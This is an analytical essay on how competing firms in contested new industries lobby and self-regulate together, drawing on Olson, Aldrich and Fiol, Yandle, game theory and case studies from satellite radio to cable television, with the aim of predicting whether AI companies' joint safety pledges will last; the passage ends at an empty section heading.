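# How rival firms in contested new industries campaign together for acceptance, and what this predicts about AI companies' joint safety commitments

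## What a contested new industry needs, and what rivals do together to get it

Rival companies sometimes act together to defend their industry. They do so most openly in contested industries, meaning new industries whose legality, safety or morality is in public dispute, where one ban can shut out every seller. Daily fantasy sports was such an industry in October 2015. Players paid to enter a contest, picked a team of real athletes, and won or lost money according to how those athletes performed. That month, Nevada's gambling regulators ordered the companies running the contests to stop operating in the state until they had gambling licences. The two largest, FanDuel and DraftKings, competed for the same players. But FanDuel, with DraftKings' support, emailed its Nevada customers a petition against any ban, and DraftKings planned to do the same within the week, according to Digiday's *Fantasy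 fights back*. Both companies also sent Nevada customers an appeal from their shared trade association, according to Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Looks To Spark Grassroots Advocacy Effort To Protect Daily Fantasy Sports*.

The trouble had begun when press reports accused a DraftKings employee of using inside data to win money on FanDuel. Independent investigators later cleared him in an inquiry for DraftKings, but by then officials in several states were looking at the whole industry. Digiday reported that player numbers and entry fees fell at both companies from one Sunday to the next. It is impossible to say how much of that fall came from the accusation and how much from Nevada's order.

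### Familiarity and approval

The two companies lacked legitimacy, the general belief among customers, officials and the public that an industry's activity is proper and acceptable. Much of the thinking about legitimacy in new industries goes back to a 1994 article by Howard Aldrich and Marlene Fiol, "Fools Rush In? The Institutional Context of Industry Creation". The Academy of Management's entrepreneurship division gave it a foundational paper award in 2009 (Aldrich 2026, *Howard Aldrich Vitae*).

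Aldrich and Fiol distinguish between cognitive and sociopolitical legitimacy. Cognitive legitimacy is acceptance that comes from familiarity, when people know what a product is and take it for granted. It also involves producers' knowledge. *Cognitive legitimacy*, an online note on the term, quotes a definition from the 1994 article that includes knowledge of "what is needed to succeed in an industry". Unfamiliarity with a new line of business makes it hard for a founder to find trained staff, and it makes customers slow to buy. Sociopolitical legitimacy is acceptance by officials, opinion leaders and the public that the industry is right and lawful. Aldrich and Fiol say it depends on how far the new kind of business "conforms to recognized principles" and accepted rules.

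An industry can be familiar and still lack approval, as casinos do in the many places that forbid them. Daily fantasy sports resembled both a harmless old pastime, friends running a fantasy league for a season, and betting, which was also old but tightly regulated. FanDuel's petition emphasized the first resemblance. It opened with the 50 million Americans who play online fantasy sports every year, whereas an analysis by Eilers Research, which Legal Sports Report cited alongside the petition, estimated that nearly four million would play the daily games for real money in 2015. The petition also didn't mention money, though FanDuel's television advertisements were mostly about how much customers had won, according to a Boston.com article, *FanDuel launches petition to keep daily fantasy sports legal* (2015). In Aldrich and Fiol's terms, FanDuel was using the older game's familiarity to win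 approval for the newer one.

### Why a founder cannot do it alone

Any new firm is risky, but Aldrich and Fiol argue that the first firms of a new kind face extra difficulties. They have no precedents to copy, investors are sceptical, and the surrounding institutions are indifferent at best and hostile at worst. The article examines these difficulties at four levels, moving outward from the single firm, and offers one proposition at each level for each form of legitimacy. The table below follows AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Fools rush in*.

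| Level | To become familiar | To win approval |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's own firm | Use symbolic language and behaviour that make the new activity seem less radical | Tell a consistent story about it |
| The new industry | Converge on a dominant design, the version of the product that most makers settle on | Organise for collective action |
| Neighbouring industries | Promote the activity through third parties such as trade associations | Negotiate and compromise with other industries |
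| Society at large | Get the subject into educational curricula | Market and lobby collectively |

Only the top row is fully within one founder's control, since a company can choose its own words and keep its story consistent. It cannot create a dominant design alone, because a design becomes dominant only when competitors adopt it, and customers can't get used to a product while every seller offers something different under the same name. Approval is also collective, because officials mostly rule on types of business. Nevada's order applied to daily fantasy sports companies as a class, so a perfect record would not have exempted FanDuel. When one company persuades a legislator, the whole industry benefits, which gives rivals a reason to join in and also a reason to leave the work to others.

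Aldrich and Fiol presented all this as speculation. Their article contains no new data, and they remarked that hardly anyone had studied industries that failed. Without such studies, the article is a weak basis for prediction. Even if most industries on record won acceptance, and most of those had an association and a lobbying campaign, we can't conclude that these caused the acceptance, because failed industries may have had them too. The article is useful for its vocabulary and hypotheses.

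### What rivals share

Evidence on joint action by competitors has built up since 1994, but in separate parts of management research and sociology. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) brings it together in a review of 99 empirical articles from 14 journals. It defines business collective action as the concerted effort of competing firms "to construct and advance a shared interest", with aims that reach a whole industry or sector. An ordinary joint venture, by contrast, serves only the partners. More than half of the articles concern the United States and one per cent concern India, China, Japan or Iran, so the evidence that follows is largely American and European.

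Seven tools come up again and again in contested industries:

- Trade associations, which firms in one industry fund to represent them all. The Fantasy Sports Trade Association launched a coalition that held a rally outside the New York attorney general's office in November 2015, which Fortune (2015) covered.
- Model laws, drafts that an industry offers to legislators in one place after another. Uber and Lyft, rivals in ride-hailing, agreed on one with insurers in 2015 to settle who covers a driver and when.
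- Political funds, which pool money for elections. The cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple both paid into Fairshake, a committee that spent heavily on the 2024 US elections.
- Test cases, in which one firm's lawsuit settles a question for everybody. When Major League Baseball refused to license player names and statistics to a fantasy company called CBC, CBC won in court, and other fantasy companies could rely on the result.
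- Codes of conduct, written by an industry for itself. Chemical companies created theirs, Responsible Care, under pressure from campaigners after the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India.
- Certification, where someone attests that a particular firm meets a standard. The Forest Stewardship Council, which businesses and environmental groups founded together, allows its label on wood from forests that auditors have inspected.
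- Joint research bodies. American chipmakers pooled some of their research and development in a consortium called SEMATECH.

Rivals usually coordinate through a trade association, which often runs several of their other joint efforts. Buchanan and colleagues, using figures from the research group OpenSecrets, report that trade associations accounted for more than 66 per cent of the money spent by the 20 biggest US lobbying spenders in 2023.

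What an alliance does depends partly on who runs it. Buchanan and colleagues distinguish "representative" alliances, in which members count more or less equally, from "controlled" ones, in which a few large firms or a strong central office set the course. *Why Do Rival Firms Join Forces*, a short account of the review in Journal of Management Studies, reports that representative alliances tend to achieve less because they have to accommodate everyone. Controlled alliances can act more decisively, but they risk marginalising smaller members, and the resentment can undo them. The review links representative alliances to young industries with many small firms and controlled alliances to mature industries. Daily fantasy sports does not fit this pattern well because it is a young industry with two giants. A new industry that needs enormous capital from the start may not fit it either.

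### Joint campaigning and joint restraint

The seven tools serve two purposes. In joint campaigning, rivals act together to persuade government or the public to accept their industry. In joint restraint, they promise one another or the public that they will limit what they make, sell or develop. Buchanan and colleagues similarly describe collective political activity as externally directed and collective private regulation, in which firms set and monitor their own standards, as internally directed.

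Rivals who campaign together ask outsiders to allow sales. They pay dues and lend their mailing lists, but each goes on selling what it sold before. If they succeed, the result is typically a statute or a court ruling, which stands even if the alliance breaks up. Rivals who agree to restrain themselves must each give up something they could otherwise have had, such as a product, a customer or a few months' lead. They have to keep that promise every day, though any of them may gain by breaking it while the others hold back. Competition law is also much stricter with rivals who agree to produce less than with rivals who lobby together. So a long history of successful joint lobbying is poor evidence that the same firms would keep a joint promise to hold back.

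One organisation often sets standards for its members and lobbies against regulation at the same time. The Mining Association of Canada built a programme of standards, Towards Sustainable Mining, during the same period in which it lobbied against rules on the social performance of Canadian mining firms abroad. Collins and Roper (2005), quoted by Buchanan and colleagues, called this kind of behaviour "strategic schizophrenia". Buchanan and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right, because both activities keep control of the industry's conduct inside the industry. A code can itself be a campaigning tool if its main purpose is to show legislators that no law is necessary. US defence contractors, for example, drew up an ethics initiative in response to a recommendation from the Reagan administration.

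A document's label is therefore a poor guide to whether a promise is restraint or campaigning. If a firm that kept the promise would not sell less, ship later or spend noticeably more than a firm that ignored it, the promise is campaigning. It also matters whose conduct changes. Trade associations in the Dutch concrete industry worked to prevent a new market from forming in order to protect their members, so the limit on what could be sold fell on others. Rules shaped to serve established firms by keeping newer ones out are a form of regulatory capture, and a proposal for "responsible limits" on an industry can restrain a small firm and benefit a large one.

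Buchanan and colleagues conclude that collective political activity is a very powerful way to obtain particular laws, and almost always more effective than a company lobbying alone. But they report that studies of private regulation disagree, with some finding that members' social and environmental performance improved and others finding little improvement. The conclusion about lobbying may be overstated, because researchers are more likely to write up a campaign that changed a law than one that failed.

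### What "durable" means

An alliance can last in one sense but not in another. It counts as durable here only if it still exists, its terms have not been weakened, and its members do what they promised.

Whether an alliance still exists is the easiest thing to check and the least informative, because habit and dues can keep an association holding annual meetings for years after its members have stopped agreeing on anything important. Some alliances do end, though. Before the United States had a central bank, banks pooled resources to get through financial crises. Big banks that shared directors with small ones tended to cut those ties after the crisis passed, because they felt the small banks had been benefiting at their expense.

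Weakened terms are harder to spot, because the commitment keeps its name while a deadline slips or "will" becomes "aims to". Finding them means comparing the text members first agreed to with the text now in force. Whether members do what they promised is the hardest thing to check. This question hardly arises for a campaign, where members promised only to turn up and pay, but it is nearly all that matters for a promise of restraint. Answering it usually requires checks by someone independent of the firm, and where there have been none, the right entry is "unknown".

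An organisation can succeed without lasting. Buchanan and colleagues describe ad hoc organisations that businesses create for a single issue and intend to be temporary. One that wins its law and closes the next month has done its job. A commitment to restraint, however, works only while it is in force.

From 2023 to December 2026, the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, made a series of joint safety promises, including an attempt in 2026 to agree on a slower pace. How well does the record of older contested industries predict whether those promises will last? Which of the promises require the companies to give anything up?

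## Theory: why rivals cooperate and when they should be expected to stop

When a campaign wins legal status for an industry, firms that paid nothing towards it can sell as freely as the firms that did. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) built a general theory on this problem. Until then, economists had often assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. His dictionary article *collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who want a tariff on imports of their crop. The tariff raises the price for every grower, including those who paid no dues to the farm organisation that lobbied for it, and one grower's dues will almost never decide whether it passes. So a self-interested grower keeps his money and free rides, which means he benefits from the group's effort without contributing to it. If all the growers do this, nobody lobbies,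 though all of them would have been better off with a lobby.

### Small groups and big members

Free riding gets worse as a group grows. Suppose a campaign costs 20 and a favourable law would be worth 100 to the whole industry. If the industry has two equal firms, each gains 50 from the law, and either would rather pay for the whole campaign than go without the law. If it has ten equal firms, each gains 10, and none would pay for the campaign alone. When there are only two firms, each can also see when the other stops paying and respond, so they have a reason to bargain until both contribute. In a group of a million, nobody reacts when one member doesn't contribute, so bargaining never starts.

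The calculation changes when the firms differ in size. If one of the ten has 60 per cent of the sales, and so gains 60 from the law, it will pay the 20 itself, and the other nine have no reason to add anything. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw it in military alliances and cartels. It may be one reason why FanDuel and DraftKings put so much effort into defending daily fantasy sports, even though this helped every smaller operator too.

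The big firms have little power to make the rest contribute, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, a subgroup that pays for everyone cannot punish the free riders by stopping, because it would lose the benefit too. Larger groups therefore need what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has paid. American farm organisations deduct their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay, and doctors' associations offer members insurance and referrals. Established firms have more of these incentives than newcomers do. Firms hoping to enter an industry usually have no organisation at all, so the firms that lobby over its rules tend to be those already in it.

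Olson's conclusion was too pessimistic about some groups. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who called it the "zero contribution thesis", studied shared fisheries, forests and water supplies and found that small groups could sustain cooperation on their own if they watched one another and punished cheats.

### A shared name

Another reason for rivals to cooperate is that outsiders judge them together. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett examined this problem in a 2002 book chapter, *Strategic responses to the reputation commons problem*. A reputation commons is a good name that all the firms in an industry share, like a common pasture or fishery, and that any one of them can damage for the rest. A firm that cuts corners keeps all the savings, while every firm shares the loss of trust.

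Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give several reasons why outsiders lump firms together. Firms in one industry use similar methods, so an accident at one suggests the others could have one too. Outsiders often lack the knowledge to tell a careful firm from a careless one, and they remember disasters better than quiet years. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 per cent. A firm that could set itself apart would escape the problem, but good conduct may not be enough. Campaigners often target the more responsible companies because those are more likely to give in.

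Each firm has a reason to want its rivals to behave well, but it trusts them less than anyone else. After a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte, California, some clothing firms tried to form an alliance against sweatshops. Competitors stayed out because they suspected it was another sort of "backroom competition". Firms with the worst records gain the most from a shared good reputation, so they are the most eager to join a scheme and may use membership as cover.

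*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (Fauchart and Cowan, 2014) studies how European chlorine makers tried to restore their reputation after critics accused them of being unsafe. It treats an industry's reputation as a weak-link problem, in which the group's result depends heavily on its worst member. This limits Olson's point about big firms. A company with 60 per cent of the market can pay for the whole industry's lobbying, but it can't be careful on behalf of its rivals. A dominant firm should therefore make joint campaigning much easier and joint restraint only a little easier.

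Yue and Ingram think firms can overcome these obstacles if they can inspect and expel one another. Their case is the New York Clearing House Association, which the city's banks founded in 1853 to settle payments among themselves. A run on one bank could frighten the depositors of a sound one, so the banks shared a reputation commons. From the 1870s, members could borrow certificates from the association during a panic and use them instead of cash to settle with each other. Borrowers paid the lending banks 6 to 10 per cent interest, which rewarded sound banks for helping and discouraged weak ones from relying on them.

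In return, members had to hold high reserves and report their condition every week. The association could audit a member's books at any time, and it suspended or expelled banks that refused to share the burden in a crisis. Yue, Ingram and a colleague estimated that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56 per cent, after adjusting for which banks chose to join. The association had 50 to 60 members, far more than the handful of firms Olson was optimistic about. The number of members seems to matter less when they can check each other's books and cheats would lose something valuable.

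The conditions were unusual, though. The bankers worked in one city, knew one another and understood each other's business, and no central bank yet existed to do this job. The association also protected only its members. In the panic of 1907 it refused to help trust companies, newer competitors it had kept out, and this made the crisis worse. Political support for public regulation grew, and the Federal Reserve replaced the clearing houses in 1914.

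### Holding back to head off a law

An industry may also restrain itself because it fears stricter legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this choice and tested the model on emissions data. In their model, the public must spend time and money to win a law, so firms can deter a campaign by improving just enough that a law is no longer worth pursuing.

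Suppose, for example, that a law would give the public protection worth 10, and campaigners would have to spend 4 to get it passed. If the industry does nothing, the campaigners would come out 6 ahead, so they press for the law. If the industry voluntarily provides protection worth 6, the law would add only 4, which is no more than the campaigners would spend, so they have no reason to start. The firms avoid a political fight and provide 4 units less protection than the law would have required.

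The amount of restraint then depends on the strength of the threat. If the issue drops out of the news and the cost of winning a law rises to 9, the firms need to offer only 1. If it rises above 10, they need to offer nothing. The cost is often high to begin with, because the public is the kind of large group that Olson expected to stay unorganised. A very strong threat may also end voluntary restraint. If campaigning costs almost nothing, the firms would have to offer nearly everything the law would demand, and they may prefer to wait to see whether the law passes.

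Whether firms keep a commitment after the threat fades depends on what they committed to. A factory that fitted filters to avoid a law will probably leave them in place, since it has already spent the money. A promise to wait before selling a product costs money each time the firm keeps it, so the firm saves money by dropping it as soon as legislators lose interest. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King comes to a similar view from studying real programmes. He writes that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful often bring in third parties to check compliance.

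### When firms want the rule

Firms sometimes favor regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that in 1976 he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew a good deal, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that industries want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a well-designed rule can provide all three while appearing to serve the public.

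Yandle's 1983 article takes its name from American laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close legal competitors for a day. Economists already had a theory of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms come to control the rules meant for them. George Stigler had added an account of which interest groups win, and Sam Peltzman had pointed out that no group gets everything, because regulators must balance competing demands. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that his contribution was to explain why moral argument matters in such bargains. Politicians need a respectable reason, which the Baptists supply, as well as money and support, which the bootleggers supply.

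Bootleggers and Baptists want different things from the same law, so they differ over its details. Bootleggers would not back a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition but just as much drinking. Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, under which every new coal-fired power station had to install costly scrubbers, devices that clean the smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did eastern producers of dirty coal, because the rule took away the advantage of cleaner western coal. Yandle advises looking for rules that require a particular technology instead of a result, and for rules that are stricter on new plants than on old ones.

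Susan Dudley, a later regulator, found the same alliances under several presidents. Her *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) adds that the winning moral arguments can vary greatly between administrations. The label is also used as an accusation. NetChoice's *Beware the “Bootleggers and Baptists” of Online Sports Gaming* applies it to FanDuel and DraftKings, and critics have made capture charges against AI companies. Yandle remarked that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This is a weakness of the theory, because almost any rule makes money for somebody, and finding the firm that profits doesn't show why the rule passed. Evidence that a firm lobbied for the particular clause that burdens its rivals is much stronger.

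These alliances break up when protection holds the protected firms back more than it helps them. The American telephone monopoly AT&T operated under rules that kept other firms out of its business but also barred it from other businesses. When microwave, satellite and computer technology made those other businesses look more profitable than its own, the monopoly became much less attractive to AT&T.

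### A repeated game

A firm can sincerely want an agreement and still do better by breaking it. Economists study this temptation with repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again and can respond to what the others did last time. Imagine an industry whose firms have agreed to hold back a practice that alarms officials. The numbers are invented:

- In each period, a firm that keeps the agreement earns 10, as long as the others keep it too.
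- A firm that breaks it while the others hold back earns 18 until they find out, which takes one period.
- After that the agreement is dead, and every firm earns 4 in each period.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm cares about later periods. Call this weight the discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, then 10 earned next period is worth 9 today, and 10 earned the period after that is worth 8.1. The two choices are worth:

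Keep: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

Break: 18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, which means δ ≥ 8/14, or about 0.57. The 8 is what a firm gains by cheating in the period before the others notice (18 − 10), and the 14 is how far its earnings then fall (18 − 4). A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values keeping the agreement at 100 and cheating at 54. At 0.5 the values are 20 and 22, so the firm cheats.

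Now suppose that the industry wins acceptance. A public breakdown might have brought a ban while the industry's legality was in doubt, but a statute now protects it. The payoff after a breakdown therefore rises from 4 to 8, the condition becomes 10 ≥ 18 − 10δ, and the discount factor needed rises to 0.8. A firm with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep its word before the law passed and break it afterwards, even though it was no less patient or honest. In this game, a successful campaign for acceptance weakens any promise of restraint that the same firms have made.

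Slow detection also makes the agreement harder to sustain. If the other firms take two periods to detect cheating, the cheat earns 18 in both periods before falling to 4. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile when 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ², which requires δ² to be at least 8/14 and δ at least about 0.76. If the industry has also won acceptance, δ must be at least about 0.89.

The game so far leaves out the number of firms. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, includes it. The report covers firms that keep prices high only because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. This harms customers, but the same calculation applies here. With n equal firms, each gets 1/n of the profit while prices stay high. A firm that undercuts the rest takes all of the profit for one period, and then a price war leaves everyone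 with none. Cooperation therefore lasts only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The threshold rises because a member of a larger group has more business to take from the others and a smaller share of the profit to lose.

They also consider firms that cannot see what their rivals charge. A firm that sells nothing in some period doesn't know whether a rival has cheated or customers have stayed away. If it always assumed the rival was innocent, the rival could cheat safely. So the firms have to start a price war whenever sales collapse, and keep it short because there may have been no cheating. The agreement can therefore break down temporarily even when every member has kept it.

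### Patience and the approaching prize

The discount factor combines how patient a firm is with how likely the contest is to continue. Suppose a firm values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, but each year there is a 40 per cent chance that a decisive breakthrough ends the contest for good. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and cooperation fails even in the easiest version of the game. A winner-take-most race therefore makes patient firms behave like impatient ones. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same rule for the discount factor in markets where one innovation can wipe out the existing firms.

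Their version assumes that cheating doesn't improve a firm's chance of making the breakthrough, but in a race it often would. If a period's head start raised the cheat's chance of winning a prize worth 100 by five percentage points, the payoff from cheating would rise from 18 in the basic game to 23, and the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation would rise from 0.57 to 0.68.

Growth, by contrast, makes cooperation easier, because tomorrow's profits are larger than today's and firms have more to lose by breaking the agreement. With growth of 20 per cent a year, the effective discount factor rises from 0.54 to about 0.65, enough to sustain the basic agreement. But a growing market also attracts new firms, and Ivaldi and colleagues show that the prospect of entry makes cooperation harder. It isn't obvious which effect is larger in a booming new industry.

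### What to look for, and what may be wrong

Four predictions follow that one can check against the history of real industries.

- **Alliances weaken after the threat passes.** Members should soften their terms or stop complying soon after a favourable law or ruling. A code that keeps its force for years after acceptance would count against this. A campaign group that closes after winning would not count for it.
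- **Alliances weaken as they gain members.** This is hard to separate from the previous prediction, because acceptance also attracts new firms.
- **Alliances weaken when detection is slow.** Promises that outsiders can check quickly should last longer than promises about what happens inside a company.
- **Alliances weaken as a prize approaches.** Firms should abandon promises more often when they believe that a decisive lead is within reach, even if officials are as hostile as before.

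These predictions are less reliable for real firms, which are unequal. If the market leader would earn 8 after a breakdown and everyone else 4, the leader needs a discount factor of at least 0.8 to keep cooperating, while the others need only 0.57. The agreement therefore holds only if the leader values future profits enough to keep to it. Ivaldi and colleagues find that a firm with lower costs is harder to discipline because it has less to fear from a price war. Inequality helps a group pay for lobbying, but it should make it harder for the group's members to restrain themselves.

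No one knows the payoffs either. A firm that expects a ban after a breakdown, and so puts its later earnings at 1, can cooperate at a discount factor of 0.47. A firm that expects officials not to react may need 0.8. Two firms in the same position can therefore behave differently because they read the politics differently. Even where cooperation can pay, the theory doesn't show that it will happen. If all the firms expect one another to cheat, they will cheat, which confirms their expectations.

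The game also treats a company as a single decision-maker that cares only about profit, although managers and staff sometimes keep a promise because they believe in it. But conviction can also weaken an agreement. Firms deter cheating by threatening to abandon the agreement themselves if a rival breaks it. If they agreed to hold back because the product is dangerous, carrying out that threat increases the danger. The firms that care most about the danger will be the least willing to retaliate, and a rival that knows this has less reason to keep its word.

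## Field studies: how new industries behaved before and after they were accepted

Several researchers have each followed a new industry for ten years or more, recording what its firms did as customers, courts and officials came to accept it. Their work is only a rough test of the theory's prediction that alliances weaken once the threat to an industry has passed, because most of them studied how industries win acceptance and few looked for when cooperation ended.

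### Agreeing on what the product is

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from satellite radio, which broadcasts from space to subscribers' cars and homes. In 1990 a start-up asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, for frequencies. Ordinary radio stations opposed the request through their trade association for seven years. In 1997 the FCC licensed only two companies, which became XM and Sirius.

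Navis and Glynn (2010), in *How New Market Categories Emerge*, traced satellite radio from 1990 to 2005. They took every fourth press release the industry's two companies issued from 1999 onwards, discarded those with no real content, and coded the remaining 238 by whether they promoted satellite radio or the company. They did the same with 243 reports by investment analysts, and also examined newspaper headlines and share prices. They considered the industry accepted once its product was widely sold and consumers had adopted it, which they dated to 2002, when subscriptions took off and chains such as Wal-Mart were selling the radios.

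Before 2002, Sirius and XM each played down their lead over the other. Sirius had all its satellites in space five months before XM, but presented the launch as progress for satellite radio as a whole. XM was ahead in receiver chips and played that down too. When XM won an exclusive deal with General Motors, Sirius responded that "any satellite radio in any car is good for both satellite services".

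The modesty ended in 2002, when Sirius began to call itself the "premier" satellite broadcaster and XM called itself the "leading" one. They then outbid each other for exclusive programmes, with Sirius paying $500 million for the talk-show host Howard Stern and XM paying $650 million for baseball. Claims to a shared identity fell from 0.43 per press release in 1999–2001 to none in 2003–2005, while claims to a distinct identity rose from 0.02 to 0.77. The share of new programming partners that worked with both companies at some point also fell, from 22 per cent of those signed in the early period to 4 per cent of those signed in the later one.

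This fits the prediction only if acceptance means acceptance by customers. The FCC had approved the industry five years earlier, and the companies went on praising satellite radio as a whole long after radio stations had lost the fight over approval. A simpler explanation is that companies with nothing to sell have little reason to attack each other's products. XM's subscriber numbers only began to grow in late 2001, when Sirius had no subscribers. Navis and Glynn show that the two firms already differed before 2002, so they did have something to boast about, but this doesn't separate the effect of acceptance from the effect of having customers to compete for.

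Many people doubted that early American cars worked, so newspapers and motoring clubs held races and reliability contests in which cars had to complete a set course in public. *The Social Construction of Reputation* (1994), the sociologist Hayagreeva Rao's study of these contests from 1895 to 1912, found that makers with more victories were more likely to stay in business. Every car that finished was evidence that cars in general could be trusted, and the results also helped buyers choose between makers. Makers therefore built up their industry while competing with each other. Rao measured the survival of individual firms, so his study doesn't show when the public came to accept cars.

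### Beating a common opponent

Subscription television met much fiercer opposition. *Entrepreneurship in Regulated Markets* (Gurses and Ozcan, 2015) compares two attempts to introduce it in the United States between 1949 and 1985. One sent scrambled signals through the air to a decoder in the viewer's home, and the other used cables. Gurses and Ozcan wrote a history of each from FCC annual reports, trade journals, 204 New York Times articles and 15 recorded interviews with cable pioneers, then looked for what the successful firms had done differently.

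The promoters of over-the-air paid television did little except ask the FCC for permission, even though their service seemed to have the advantage over cable. They included the television manufacturer Zenith and the film company Paramount, and equipping a community of 2,000 homes cost at most about $42,000, against $92,000 for cable. Broadcasters and cinema owners, meanwhile, campaigned together, calling existing television "free TV" and warning that paid television would destroy it. Zenith first applied to run a test in 1949, and the FCC did not authorise the service nationally until 1969.

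Cable operators started as small businesses that brought existing channels to towns with poor reception. A few of them met in Pennsylvania in 1951 to discuss new taxes, found they shared other interests, and founded a national association the next year. Broadcasters welcomed them at first because they enlarged the audience for advertisements, but relations worsened when some operators began selling their own programmes. In 1964 Californians voted two to one to ban pay television. The courts overturned the ban, but by then the company it targeted had gone bankrupt. The FCC began regulating cable in 1965, and by 1969 it was barring cable companies from showing films less than ten years old.

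In response, the association stopped calling cable a harmless extension of broadcasting and began presenting it as a new technology with room for local news, school programmes, church services and channels for ethnic minorities. Schools and churches took up the service, and a presidential committee and the Justice Department urged the FCC to relax its rules. In 1977 six cable companies won a court ruling that the restrictions violated their right to free speech, and by 1985 a new law and a Supreme Court decision had removed the rest.

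Gurses and Ozcan conclude that winning over the public and other parts of government first works better than petitioning a regulator who is close to the established firms. Their comparison supports this, but the two services differed in other ways too. Because cable used wires, it fell outside the FCC's usual powers and had about 15 years to grow before the rules arrived. It also benefited from a general turn towards deregulation in the 1970s, as Gurses and Ozcan acknowledge.

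The same history contains an example of free riding. After the cable companies won in 1977, the FCC lifted the same restrictions from the over-the-air services, which had not brought the case. Eleven more over-the-air services had opened by 1980. They gained little in the end, since cable already reached far more homes. By 1983 the over-the-air services had 1.5 million customers and pay cable had 28 million.

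Makers of dietary supplements faced opposition from the regulator itself, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Playing cat and mouse* (Ozcan and Gurses, 2018) describes the contest between them over which legal category the products belonged in. The firms first won over consumers, who then pressured other parts of government into overruling the FDA. An earlier version of the work, based on archives (Ozcan and Gurses, 2016), describes how the firms moved their products from one category to another until they obtained a new one in the 1990s. It attributes much of the industry's 1,000 per cent growth over the following decade to the new category. That figure looks high, because other estimates put the market at $4 billion in 1994 and just over $40 billion about 25 years later.

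Supplement companies worked together to win the 1994 law that created the new category. The law lets companies sell supplements without first getting the FDA's approval. Their joint success did not prevent a later national safety crisis caused by products containing ephedra, a herbal stimulant.

### Which members gain

An association that speaks for a whole industry may still help some of its members more than others. The best statistical evidence comes from electricity generation. In 1978 Congress required utilities, which were regional monopolies, to buy power from independent plants. Sine, Haveman and Tolbert (2005), in *Risky Business?*, studied 2,067 of these plants in California and New York between 1980 and 1992, using federal filings and 52 interviews with founders, managers and technical staff. They separated plants that used established technology, mostly burning natural gas or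 coal, from plants that used novel technology, such as wind, solar and geothermal power. They estimated how various events changed the rate at which people founded each kind.

Events that made the whole sector look safer helped plants using novel technology more than those using established technology. After the Supreme Court upheld the main rules in 1983, the founding rate rose by about 40 per cent for novel plants and 27 per cent for established ones. Favourable and neutral press coverage also helped novel plants more. State trade associations helped established plants more. When one formed, the founding rate rose by 89 per cent for established plants and only 22 per cent for novel ones, and the variety of new plants fell by 34 per cent.

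The reason seems to be who ran the associations. California's began as a lobby for cogenerators, plants that capture waste heat from industrial processes, and more than 99 per cent of these burned fossil fuels. In 1987, over half of the association's directors came from cogeneration firms. Its conferences then presented these firms' know-how as best practice. Wind and solar companies could join, but they had less money and time to help run it.

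The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. There were only two associations, and in the data on established plants, having an association correlates at 0.95 with the number of such plants already operating. Sine and colleagues adjusted their variables to remove this kind of overlap, but the adjustment itself affects the size of the estimated effect. The 22 per cent estimate also leaves out indirect help, so if the associations won better laws and more press coverage, they did more for novel technology than it suggests.

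Disputes over what a product is for can have the same effect as a lopsided board. *From farms to fuel tanks* (2019) examines fuel made from crops and other biological sources in the United States, where groups with different aims competed to define what was valuable about biodiesel. Their arguments influenced which technologies and products entrepreneurs developed. Agreeing on a definition therefore also means deciding which firms will fit the market best.

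### A sequence pieced together from several industries

These researchers measured acceptance in very different ways, and only Navis and Glynn measured a decline in cooperation.

| Industry | Sign of acceptance | Sign that cooperation had ended |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite radio, 1990–2005 | Wide sale and adoption by consumers, dated to 2002 | Claims to be better than the rival, and exclusive partners |
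| Pay television, 1949–1985 | Court rulings, FCC decisions and a 1984 law | None |
| Dietary supplements, to the 1990s | A new legal category | None; the focus is the contest with the regulator |
| Independent power, 1980–1992 | A Supreme Court ruling, state support, number of plants and press coverage | None; the study measures who gained from associations |
| Cars, 1895–1912 | Survival of the makers that won contests | None |

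The studies suggest a common sequence. Firms settle on a shared description of what they sell, face a shared opponent, win recognition, and then compete over who benefits from the new rules. No single study shows the whole sequence. XM and Sirius came close to it, but they later competed over customers and programmes, and the rules treated them alike. Power plant firms did divide over who benefited, but the division began before recognition was secure. California's association formed in 1982, a year before the Supreme Court ruling, and already leaned towards one kind of firm.

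The order varies too. Cable operators had an association before they had a serious opponent, and they changed how they described cable only after the FCC had acted against them. So the sequence is useful for knowing what to look for in a new industry, but it's a poor guide to when each step will happen.

### What these histories cannot show

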